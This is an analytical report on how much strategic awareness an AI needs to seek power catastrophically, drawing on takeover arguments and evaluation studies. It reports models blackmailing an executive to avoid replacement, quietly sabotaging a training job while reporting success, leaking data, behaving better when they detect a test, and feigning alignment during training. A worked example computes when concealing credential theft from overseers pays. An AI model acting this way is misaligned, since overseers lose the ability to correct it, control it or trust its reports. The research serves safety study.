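# Local and global strategic awareness: how much an AI system must understand to seek power on a catastrophic scale

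## Strategic awareness in the argument that AI could take power

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), a system has strategic awareness when it can predict with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power, and uses those predictions to make its plans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) made strategic awareness one of three properties that define the kind of AI system he considers dangerous. He is concerned that such systems could permanently take control of the world's future away from people, against their wishes.

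Arguments that AI could take power usually assume a system that understands what power would do for it. This strategic awareness comes in degrees. Local awareness is limited to the task and its technical surroundings, so a system may grasp only that a password or extra computing power would help it finish the task. Global awareness extends to governments, militaries, economies and publics, and a system that has it may be able to predict how a government, an army or a bank would respond if it tried to take something from them. How much awareness an AI system would need to cause a catastrophe depends on the details of the argument.

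### Power, goals and misalignment

Carlsmith uses "power" broadly, to mean anything that many different agents could use for many different ends, such as money, computing hardware, skilled labour and influence over other people. An agent is a system that makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. Carlsmith applies words such as "plan" and "objective" to a machine wherever its behaviour is similar enough to human planning that the words help us predict what it will do, without implying that the machine has an inner life.

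Agents pursue final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because these help with something else. A person may want a driving licence only in order to take a job. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that some instrumental goals serve so many final goals that an observer can predict part of an agent's behaviour without knowing what it ultimately wants. A robot cannot fetch coffee once it has been destroyed, so survival helps it with that errand and nearly any other. More resources, more information and better reasoning also help with many goals. Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence, and most of these instrumental goals are forms of power. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea but doubts how much it predicts, except for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

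Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour "misaligned" only if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If a system trading on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a price, the loss does not count as misaligned behaviour. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the system was pursuing the goal they gave it. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation.

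Misaligned behaviour does not always involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the system has not tried to acquire anything, and it will not resist engineers who step in to correct it. If it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or fought the engineers' efforts to take the grid out of its control, it would be engaged in misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith thinks this kind of behaviour poses the gravest risk because people then face an active opponent, whereas radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it.

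The feared outcome is disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way of regaining it. They distinguish this from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, since people could lose their influence and remain alive and even prosperous. Disempowerment also does not require a single ruling machine. Carlsmith points out that no one person or institution governs the world today, yet chimpanzees have no say in how humans run it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems seize power and human disempowerment follows.

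### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. The labels below come from Thorstad's critique of the argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), and the percentages are the probabilities Carlsmith gave in 2021.

1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (65%).
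2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems meet situations in which, because of problems with their objectives, they seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
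5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows, in total, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

Multiplying these figures gives a probability of about 5%. Carlsmith raised this estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He describes the numbers as subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

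Besides strategic awareness, the first premise includes two properties, advanced capability and agentic planning. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power when done very well, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A system that excelled only at hacking could therefore qualify. Carlsmith accepts that a condition this loose includes some systems that might not be very threatening. A system does agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans using a world model, an internal representation from which it predicts the results of its actions.

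Carlsmith sees a very big gap between the fourth premise, which sets a threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, and the fifth, which requires full disempowerment. He thinks it more likely than not that the damage would stop short of that. A trillion dollars is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. He also cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and the pandemic did not permanently disempower anyone on a national scale, let alone a global one. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that showing AI could do severe harm does not show that the harm would be permanent, and that each step from one to the other needs its own support.

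### What strategic awareness means

Under Carlsmith's definition, an agent has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and well informed enough to represent "with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot" (the results) of getting and keeping various kinds of power over people and the world around them. The agent must therefore both have a suitable model and use it to plan.

Carlsmith adds that strategic awareness "comes in degrees", and he offers two questions as a loose guide. A strategically aware agent could answer them about as well as a human can:

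- What would happen if I had access to more computing power?
- What would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off?

AlphaGo, which defeated the world's leading players of the board game Go, fails this test. It plans superbly, but its model covers only the board, so it cannot represent owning more computers. Carlsmith thought that the self-driving cars of 2021 failed too, because they worked from a route map and short-term predictions of traffic. Language models such as GPT-3, which learn to predict text, were harder to classify. Such a model might have absorbed a good deal about how the world works and still lack strategic awareness, because it did not use that knowledge to choose its own actions. For example, it might write an excellent business plan on request without pursuing the plan itself.

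These examples are old, and AI systems now routinely plan and act on their own. In a later essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith judged that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on how they plan and what they aim for. One of these conditions, which is close to strategic awareness, is that the agent's model of the world must be good enough for it to recognise routes to power and how useful that power would be to it.

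The argument requires strategic awareness because an incentive to seek power has no effect on an agent that cannot detect it, however useful power would be. The reasoning behind the third and fourth premises is roughly this. Suppose an agent is planning in pursuit of a faulty objective, and power would help it reach that objective. If its world model puts it in a position to notice this, we should expect it to seek power unless something else prevents it.

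The second premise also depends partly on strategic awareness. A company that wants to automate its business strategy needs a system that understands what gives companies influence in its market, and a military planner needs something similar. Even when a system doesn't need such knowledge, keeping it out could be difficult. Developers train language models on huge quantities of text from the internet, which Carlsmith notes is a poor way to limit what a system understands about its own position.

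Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, had already described a closely related idea. *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an agent that understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that the programmers around it are agents whose behaviour it can model, and that it belongs to a complicated world that can affect its goals. The main example is shutdown. Yudkowsky expects that once an agent understands it can do nothing after the computer is turned off, it will by default look for ways to prevent that. If it can also model the programmers' beliefs and goals, it may look for ways to influence their decision. Neither step requires the agent to understand much beyond the people who run it. Yudkowsky includes the wider world in his list but doesn't indicate how much of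 it the agent has to understand.

### Passing the test without understanding the world

Carlsmith's two questions also leave open how much an AI system must understand. An AI agent might, for example, test software on a company's servers. It predicts that with more computing power it could run its tests in parallel and finish on Tuesday instead of Friday. It also predicts that if it tried to stop people from turning it off, perhaps by copying itself to a second machine, an engineer would notice the unexplained load and close the account. These answers are as good as many human engineers would give. To give them, the agent needs some idea of how one engineer behaves, but it doesn't need to know how a finance ministry, a general staff or an electorate would behave. If the agent is also better than the best human hackers and plans its own actions, it arguably has all three properties in the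 first premise.

The fifth premise seems much more demanding, because power-seeking has to continue despite whatever people do to reverse it. Carlsmith stresses that success would depend on the strength of the opposition as well as on the abilities of the AI systems, and that getting power on a large scale is much harder than seeking it. Some of the methods he discusses, such as breaking into computers to run more copies of a program, mainly require technical knowledge. Others, such as operating through shell companies, blackmail, lobbying and weakening public institutions, target people and organisations that will respond, and an agent that cannot predict the response will probably use these methods badly. So a system might meet the first premise and still lack what the fifth seems to require.

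One could object that the example agent does not meet the definition, because Carlsmith offers the two questions only as a rough guide and the definition itself covers different forms of power over humans, which could include political and economic power. This reading is reasonable, but it makes the first premise harder to satisfy. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) goes in the opposite direction, restating Carlsmith's argument with "situational awareness" in place of strategic awareness. A system has situational awareness in this sense if it knows that it is an AI system and whether it is in training or deployed. The review presents its claims as closely related to Carlsmith's premises, not identical to them, and the difference is considerable here because a system could know both facts about itself and have almost no idea what money or political influence would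 do for it.

Carlsmith warned that a person could use a weak notion of planning or awareness at one point in the argument and a strong one at another without noticing the change. An agent that understands its own servers may satisfy the weak notion, but it would be a mistake to assume that it also understands armies when the argument turns to disempowerment. Thorstad finds a similar jump in the argument's assumptions about motives, since an agent may want some power without wanting nearly enough to disempower humanity.

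As worded, however, the fifth premise requires only that AI systems' combined power-seeking disempower humanity. No single system has to accomplish this or even aim at it. Many agents, each holding on to its own servers, accounts and budgets, might together leave people without control, even if none of them had a model of the whole situation. Alternatively, human resistance might defeat every such attempt until some system understood governments and economies well enough to overcome it. Carlsmith's six premises are compatible with either possibility.

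## What separates local from global strategic awareness

Carlsmith treated strategic awareness as a matter of degree but did not divide the scale into levels. This report divides it into three working levels: local, organisation-level and global. These terms are not established, and the boundaries between the levels are rough.

An agent with local awareness models only its task and the technical surroundings. It leaves out people's reactions or treats them as fixed, as a shopper treats a shop's opening hours.

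An agent with organisation-level awareness also understands the people and procedures of the organisation running it. It can predict who reads the logs, who can approve a request for more access, and what would make a manager suspicious.

Global awareness extends the model to governments, militaries, economies and publics, and to how they would respond to the agent's moves.

Yudkowsky's list in Arbital fits these levels fairly well. Understanding shutdown as a technical fact belongs at the local end, and modelling the programmers belongs at the organisation level. The last item, modelling the complicated world around them, could extend to global awareness.

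### Four things that vary independently

The three levels mainly describe coverage, which is how much of the world the agent's model includes. Two agents with the same coverage can still differ in how accurate their models are, whether they use those models to plan, and whether they treat people as a fixed part of the environment or as opponents who respond.

A model can cover the whole world and still be inaccurate, as when a person believes that one secret society controls every government. An AI system with a similar model might attempt something on a global scale, but it would not have global strategic awareness, because Carlsmith's definition requires reasonable accuracy.

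An AI system can also have knowledge that it doesn't use in planning, like the language model that writes a business plan without pursuing it. A chatbot may be able to explain how sanctions work, what a central bank would do in a currency crisis and how each government would respond to the others' moves. Its knowledge is global and may be accurate, but if it only answers questions, it still has no strategic awareness. This could change quickly if a developer gave the same model tools and a long-running goal. The developer would not have to teach it any geopolitics, and the only open question would be whether the model uses what it already knows when it plans.

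AlphaGo models only the game of Go, but its model is extremely accurate. It uses this model to choose every move, and the model allows for an opponent who will reply as strongly as possible. A system can therefore plan against an adversary without knowing which adversaries exist.

An agent trying to evade a security team can treat the team as a fixed part of its surroundings or as an opponent that responds. For example, an agent that knows the team checks the logs at midnight may do anything suspicious just afterwards. This agent has a model of people, but it assumes their schedule won't change. A better model would include the possibility that the team finds something odd on Tuesday and starts checking every hour on Wednesday.

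### A worked example: taking extra credentials

Suppose an agent has a task that it will probably fail if it stays within its permissions. It has noticed some login credentials that would give it wider access, and it has three options:

- Staying within its limits gives a 10% chance of success.
- Taking the credentials openly gives a 60% chance.
- Taking them quietly gives a 50% chance, because hiding its tracks makes the work slower and more awkward.

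Finishing the task is worth 1 to the agent and failing is worth 0. An agent with a purely local model compares expected values of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.50 and chooses the highest, which is to take the credentials openly. It has no reason to hide, because its model doesn't include anyone watching.

The model can also include overseers, who notice open taking 90% of the time and quiet taking 20% of the time. If they notice, they stop the run and the task fails. Open taking now completes the task only if it works and nobody notices, so its value is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. Quiet taking is worth 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. Staying within limits is still worth 0.10, so the agent takes the credentials quietly.

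Finally, suppose discovery has consequences beyond this task. The company might withdraw the agent from all its other work, or a regulator might restrict every system of the same kind. We can represent these consequences as a loss of 2, twice the value of the task. Quiet taking is then worth 0.40 − (0.20 × 2) = 0 and open taking is worth 0.06 − (0.90 × 2) = −1.74, so the agent does best by staying within its limits.

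| What the agent's model includes | Within limits | Open taking | Quiet taking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the computers | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Open taking |
| Also overseers who stop the run | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.40 | Quiet taking |
| Also a cost of 2 for discovery | 0.10 | −1.74 | 0.00 | Within limits |

These invented numbers illustrate why wider awareness changes the kind of power-seeking as well as the amount. In the first two rows, the agent has the same objective and takes the same thing. It does so openly in the first row, where an engineer would probably spot the violation within the hour, but conceals it once it takes its overseers into account. When it also considers the wider consequences, it no longer commits the violation.

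The restraint in the last row is fragile because the agent still has whatever objective made the credentials attractive. With a discovery cost of 2, taking them quietly becomes the best option again if the agent finds a method that overseers notice less than 16% of the time. If the discovery cost is below 1.5, taking them quietly is the best option even at the original detection rate. The discovery cost also affects the decision only if the agent's time horizon, meaning how far ahead it aims for outcomes, extends past the current task.

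Accuracy and responsiveness matter here too. If the agent believes that overseers notice quiet taking 20% of the time and the true figure is 90%, it will take the credentials and usually get caught. Or suppose 20% is correct at first, but the overseers tighten their checks after catching another agent and now notice 85% of quiet attempts. Even with no further penalty, quiet taking is then worth only 0.075, less than staying within limits, but an agent that treats the detection rate as constant will miss the change.

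A model that includes people also gives the agent options the table leaves out. The agent might persuade an administrator to grant the credentials, or give the overseers a reason to look elsewhere. It can consider these moves only if it represents people as having beliefs it could change. At the global level, the same would apply to lobbying a regulator or winning over public opinion.

### What behaviour reveals about awareness

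It would be convenient if observers could infer an agent's level of awareness from whether it hides. Unfortunately, training can produce concealment without any planning about overseers. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, built a mathematical model of an AI system that learns by trial and error and can cheat on its tasks either overtly or in a concealed way. A monitor detects overt cheating with probability *d*<sub>O</sub> and concealed cheating with a lower probability *d*<sub>K</sub>, and concealment has an extra cost *c*. If developers withhold the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, concealed cheating pays better than overt cheating whenever

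*d*<sub>O</sub> − *d*<sub>K</sub> > *c*.

Training then makes the higher-reward behaviour more common. The system does not need to know that a monitor exists, just as insects do not need to understand a pesticide to become resistant to it. The comparison has the same structure as the credentials example, except that the training process, rather than the agent's own planning, selects the behaviour.

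Hochberg also finds that fining detected cheating increases the advantage of concealed over overt cheating. The same happens in the credentials example, where the penalty of 2 widens the gap between quiet and open taking from 0.34 to 1.74. In Hochberg's model, a fine can eliminate concealed cheating only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work, and in one of the examples the fine has to be more than 8.7 times the reward.

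Real language models also do not reliably calculate the way the example assumes. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier with the right certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied 100% of the time. After the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for its Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%.

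Gemini 3 Flash's choices evidently depended on the wording of the rule as well as the expected cost of breaking it. When the expected fine was small, the model seemed to weigh it against the saving. In another version, the instructions described the rule as optional, an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200. Breaking the rule was clearly the more expensive choice, but Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18% of the time. Buying toner from the wrong supplier isn't power-seeking, but the experiment suggests that a choice can fit a careful calculation without resulting from one.

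### The Agentic Misalignment experiments

The best-known experiments on AI agents that use knowledge of people against them come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its "Agentic Misalignment" study, described in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In the main scenario, a model working inside a fictional company learned from internal emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model could accept the replacement or blackmail the executive.

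Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. iAfrica reports much lower rates in adapted versions of the test for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (12%) and OpenAI's o3 (9%) and o4-mini (1%). The researchers adapted the test for the two OpenAI models because both had misunderstood the original prompt.

In a more extreme scenario, Nolan reports that a majority of models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and stressed that the researchers had deliberately limited the models to failure or harm, whereas real workplaces usually offer other options. The rates therefore do not estimate how often deployed agents would blackmail anyone.

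Anthropic had run an earlier version of the experiment on Claude Opus 4 alone, with instructions to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The developer Simon Willison quotes the company's finding that the model blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement's values were different.

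These models showed at least organisation-level awareness. They identified who controlled the shutdown, what he wanted to keep secret, and how a threat might change his decision. Local awareness would not have been enough, because his affair had no technical connection to the shutdown and the models could use it only by predicting how he would react.

The plan did not, however, require a model of governments, markets or public opinion. A globally aware agent with the same goal might also have chosen blackmail, even though the email leaves a written record that the executive could show to colleagues or the police. In the terms of the credentials example, an agent facing deletion has almost nothing to gain by staying within limits and little more to lose if discovered. The experiments set a lower limit on the models' awareness but provide little evidence about the upper limit. The rates do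 not measure accuracy either, because they count threats without testing whether a real executive would have given in.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whether the models used their knowledge in planning. It studied the blackmail scenario in four models that write out their reasoning before they act. For each model, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail, removed sentences one at a time, and had the model continue from that point 100 times. If removing a sentence and everything similar to it changed how often the model went on to blackmail, the sentence had probably contributed to the decision.

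Statements about self-preservation, such as declaring that the model's survival came before other ethical considerations, had almost no effect. They were also the least likely kind of sentence to return after the researchers removed them. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive to make clear that the affair would come out, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision seems to come from recognising leverage and forming a plan. This supports the view that the models used their knowledge of the executive to plan. It doesn't rule out a tendency towards self-preservation that the models never put into words.

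### Results on newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test, with no blackmail. In experiments on how to achieve this, training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%.

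A score of zero on a well-known test is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Anthropic acknowledges that training on closely related scenarios may not carry over to different ones. Such training partly explains Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate, and the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. A model may also score well because it recognises the test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being under evaluation, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Recognising a test is a limited form of awareness about overseers, and here it apparently made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

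Reduced understanding does not explain why the new Claude models became safe. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 35 workplace scenarios. Each scenario contained a threat to the agent and an opportunity to misbehave, and the agent had to discover both through its work. A separate model graded what each agent did and judged from the agent's written reasoning whether it had noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognised that using the opportunity would be wrong, and justified its choice.

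Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%. Sonnet 4.6 met all four conditions in 99.8% of its responses. It noticed the threat and the opportunity almost every time but almost never acted on the opportunity. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs but met all four conditions in only 30%, so it sometimes acted without expressing a full understanding of the situation. Awareness makes certain kinds of power-seeking possible, but these results don't support the idea that more awareness leads to more misbehaviour. The comparison depends on what the models wrote, and a model may understand more than it writes.

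Lynch and colleagues also found a case that closely resembles the move from open to quiet taking. They placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that planned to remove another model's capacity for introspection. The project lead had already overruled the agent's objection to the experiment. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered cancelling the job but reasoned that this would alert the staff, who would "likely simply restart it", so it decided to "intervene subtly". It planted a file of zeros where the program expected the real data. The training appeared to run normally but changed nothing, and Gemini reported success.

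Across 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment 19 times and hid its interference 11 times. Most other models either complied or interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time. A model that interfered openly may still have foreseen how people would react and been honest anyway. The comparison between models is also uneven, because the researchers developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also remarked in 12 runs that it might be in a test.

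Discovery may not always count against an agent. In one run, after the project lead caught Gemini 3.1 Pro tampering with the training code, the model reasoned that confessing would start a huge investigation, which would stop the experiment. It had predicted how the company would react to a misbehaving AI system and planned to use that reaction. Making discovery more disruptive is not enough to deter an agent that reasons like this.

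In a scenario where a fictional AI company published a misleading safety result, some runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed internal data outside the company, to a journalist or to government contacts. An agent needs very little understanding of a government to send it an email. To have global strategic awareness, the agent would need to predict with reasonable accuracy what the officials would do with the data, how the company and the public would respond, and how this would affect its own position.

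## How much an AI system knows and how far ahead it aims

In the credentials example, the wider consequences of discovery restrained the agent only if its objective extended past the current task. An agent's time horizon is separate from how much of the world it models. A system could understand central banks in detail and have no objective beyond this afternoon, or it could aim at outcomes fifty years away while modelling nothing outside one server room.

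### Four combinations of breadth and horizon

An agent that must get a set of software tests to pass by this evening needs only a narrow model of the world and a short horizon. It may take a password or extra processors if these speed up the tests. Once the tests pass, it has no further use for either and no reason to prepare for tomorrow. It can still do serious harm, such as by deleting another team's files to free up space, but an engineer who steps in the next morning should meet no resistance.

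An AI system can also combine a narrow model of the world with a long planning horizon. Suppose a company gives an agent the job of keeping its digital archive intact for fifty years, and the agent models only disks, networks and electricity. Spare disks, back-up power and copies of itself in other buildings would help for decades, so we should expect it to keep accumulating them. It would not foresee the finance department questioning the electricity bill, so it would probably not hide what it was doing.

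Suppose an assistant forecasts how governments will respond to a new tariff, and its objective ends when it delivers the forecast on Friday. It has a broad model of the world and may know a good deal about how people gain political influence. Even if it could carry out a plan that would give it control of a ministry's budget in March, the plan would add nothing to Friday's forecast, use up effort and might get the assistant shut down early. An AI system with broad knowledge but short-term aims therefore has little reason to attempt a takeover, which would probably take a long time and bring most of its benefits afterwards.

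An assistant with short-term aims could still do harm. It might deceive the official who grades the forecast, or threaten someone who is about to stop the run, since either could work before Friday. The argument is also weaker if an agent could gain enormous power within hours, or if many short-lived agents each leave behind access that later ones can use.

Most takeover arguments involve an agent with a broad model of the world and a long horizon. Such an agent might run an investment company to maximise its value over thirty years, and model regulators, rivals and voters. Large-scale power would serve that objective, and the agent knows enough to look for it. It could fund friendly politicians, or behave impeccably for ten years until the company could not operate without it. It also has more to lose from discovery than the software tester, so it might commit fewer small violations. Its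 owners could therefore learn little from its good conduct in small matters about what it would do once the stakes were high enough.

### Goals that outlast the task

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call goals "broadly-scoped" if they reach far into the future, concern large parts of the world, cover many kinds of task or carry over to unprecedented situations. They contrast such goals with that of the coffee-fetching robot, for which survival is useful only until it has fetched the coffee. A system with a broadly-scoped goal would have instrumental goals that are much larger in scale and last much longer.

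The definition combines several kinds of breadth that can occur separately. An agent could apply a goal such as "follow the user's instructions" to thousands of unfamiliar tasks without having any objective that outlasts them. The timeframe and scale of an agent's goals are the parts of the definition that matter for takeover.

Ngo and colleagues describe several ways such goals could arise. Developers might train systems directly on long tasks, such as doing original research or running a large organisation. Training might also favour simple goals, and "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". They think the most likely route is generalisation, in which a system applies what it learned in training to new situations. For example, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French.

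The French example shows a goal extending across languages, which is different from a goal extending across years. Ngo and colleagues also cite models that learned short versions of a computational task and then solved longer ones. This is more relevant to the argument, but a model that can solve a longer problem does not necessarily have goals for what happens after the problem ends.

The planning horizon also affects whether a faulty goal survives training. Ngo and colleagues describe a system whose learned goal favours a different action from the one developers reward. If the system plans only for immediate results, it takes the action its goal favours, loses reward, and training changes that goal. If it plans far ahead and understands that it is in training, it can take the rewarded action so that training leaves its goal alone, then act on that goal later. This strategy requires some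 understanding of developers and their methods but no model of governments or armies, so a long horizon can make an agent with only organisation-level awareness considerably harder to correct.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "scheming" to describe a model performing well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model needs a goal that reaches beyond the training episode, and Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural unit such as one game or one conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training pressures the model to produce results. If a developer treats each conversation as a separate episode but rewards the model when the user returns the next day, the incentivised episode is longer than one conversation.

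Training does not directly reward a model for outcomes after the incentivised episode, but the model could still acquire goals about them. Carlsmith discusses two ways this could happen. A model might learn a goal with no end date, such as increasing a company's profits, before it has any idea of gaming its training. Or training might push a model towards a long-term goal because a model with such a goal would see a reason to score well. Developers could try to remove these goals by offering the model chances to trade reward now for gains later and penalising it when it accepts. This becomes less reliable once the model can recognise the offer as a test.

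### Whether long-term goals require a broad model

The archive agent might seem an unstable type, since an agent would presumably have to understand the people around it to succeed over fifty years. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that supports part of this intuition.

They represent the environment as a set of states, with probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. They assume that:

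- there are finitely many states and at least two actions;
- the agent can reach every state from every other;
- the probabilities never change;
- the agent sees the current state fully and chooses its actions without randomness.

The agent receives goals made up of subgoals. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth *n*.

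Under these assumptions, anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can reconstruct the environment's probabilities. For a transition with true probability *P*, the error in the reconstructed value is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof works by giving the agent either-or choices. Suppose a request for more server time has a 20% chance of approval. The researcher tells the agent to begin with action *a* if it will aim for at most *k* approvals in the next 100 requests, and with action *b* if it will aim for more than *k*. More than 5 approvals is likely and more than 50 is unlikely, so a competent agent chooses *b* when *k* is 5 and *a* when *k* is 50. It switches when *k* is close to 20. The researcher can therefore infer the 20% figure from the agent's choices, even if the agent doesn't store it as an explicit number.

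The table applies the bound to a shallow goal and a deep one, then varies the failure rate and the probability.

| Goal depth *n* | Failure rate δ | True probability *P* | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 401 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 401 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 401 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0024 |

At depth 5, the theorem guarantees very little, since the reconstructed chance of approval could be anywhere from zero to 50%. At depth 401, it must be between 17% and 23%. With goals that deep, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must encode the probability to within 9 percentage points.

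The last row matters most for takeover. Its maximum error is more than twice the true probability, so an agent can be very competent at deep goals without distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand event from an impossible one. Richens and colleagues note that agents with imperfect performance or limited depth need not learn rare transitions. Most agents would rarely encounter a government's emergency response to an AI system, and they might do their ordinary work very well without having learned anything about it.

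Richens and colleagues also consider agents whose goals must all be achieved immediately after the first action. They prove that even if such an agent makes perfect choices, it need not encode the probabilities, and nobody can recover a useful estimate of them from its behaviour. This shows only that an agent doesn't need a detailed world model to be competent at such short-term goals. It may still have one, as a chatbot does when it has learned one from text.

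In a small experiment, the researchers trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. The reconstructed probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate given by the theorem. The theorem's conclusion may hold for agents that are good at most tasks but fail completely at a few, at least in simple environments.

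### What the theorem leaves open

Depth is the number of subgoals in a goal, regardless of how long they take. "Ensure that the archive still exists in fifty years" has a distant outcome but might count as a single subgoal, and the error bound is trivial for goals of depth one. An agent could therefore have a long time horizon without the theorem implying that it knows anything.

The theorem also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. If that environment consists of disks and networks, deep competence requires an accurate model of disks and networks, but not of parliaments. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model does not have to capture every aspect of an environment. An agent with a long horizon therefore needs an accurate model of the area in which it is competent, and the model needs to be broad only if that area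 is broad.

In practice, people affect most things that last for decades. If the archive agent could keep its archive safe through budget cuts, a change of owner and a new privacy law, its choices would have to reflect how those events unfold. However, an agent can aim fifty years ahead and fail in the first year because a manager does something that its model left out. The theorem applies to agents that succeed, but even an agent with a very poor model can have a long-term objective and try to gain power to achieve it.

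Two of the assumptions also fit badly with a struggle between AI systems and people. The first is that probabilities stay constant, which would be false if overseers tightened their checks after an incident. The second is that the agent can reach every state from every other, which rules out permanent changes such as a final shutdown or a successful takeover. Even a proof that an agent had an excellent model of its ordinary work would not show that it could predict a shutdown or a takeover.

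Richens and colleagues add that they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a world model, leaving open whether the agent plans with it. Strategic awareness requires the agent to use the model in planning, so the theorem alone cannot show that an agent is strategically aware.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the theorem's restrictions by extending it to agents that choose partly at random and agents that cannot see the full state of their environment, provided the failure rate is below one half. In the second case, the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes also warns that the result for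 partly hidden environments may fail if agents are penalized for taking longer, as agents with deadlines are.

### Limiting the task: Drexler's AI services

If takeover requires both broad knowledge and distant aims, developers might prevent it by withholding either one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes building advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. Developers would limit each service's purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects. For example, one system would run cancer research experiments in particular laboratories, and another would write up the results.

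These limits apply mainly to what a service does and how far ahead it aims. Drexler also discusses restricting the information that reaches a service, but he argues that a bounded task does not require bounded knowledge, and he accepts broad models as long as the horizons are short. For example, a translation system works better if it knows a lot about the subjects people write about, and its task still ends with the translated text.

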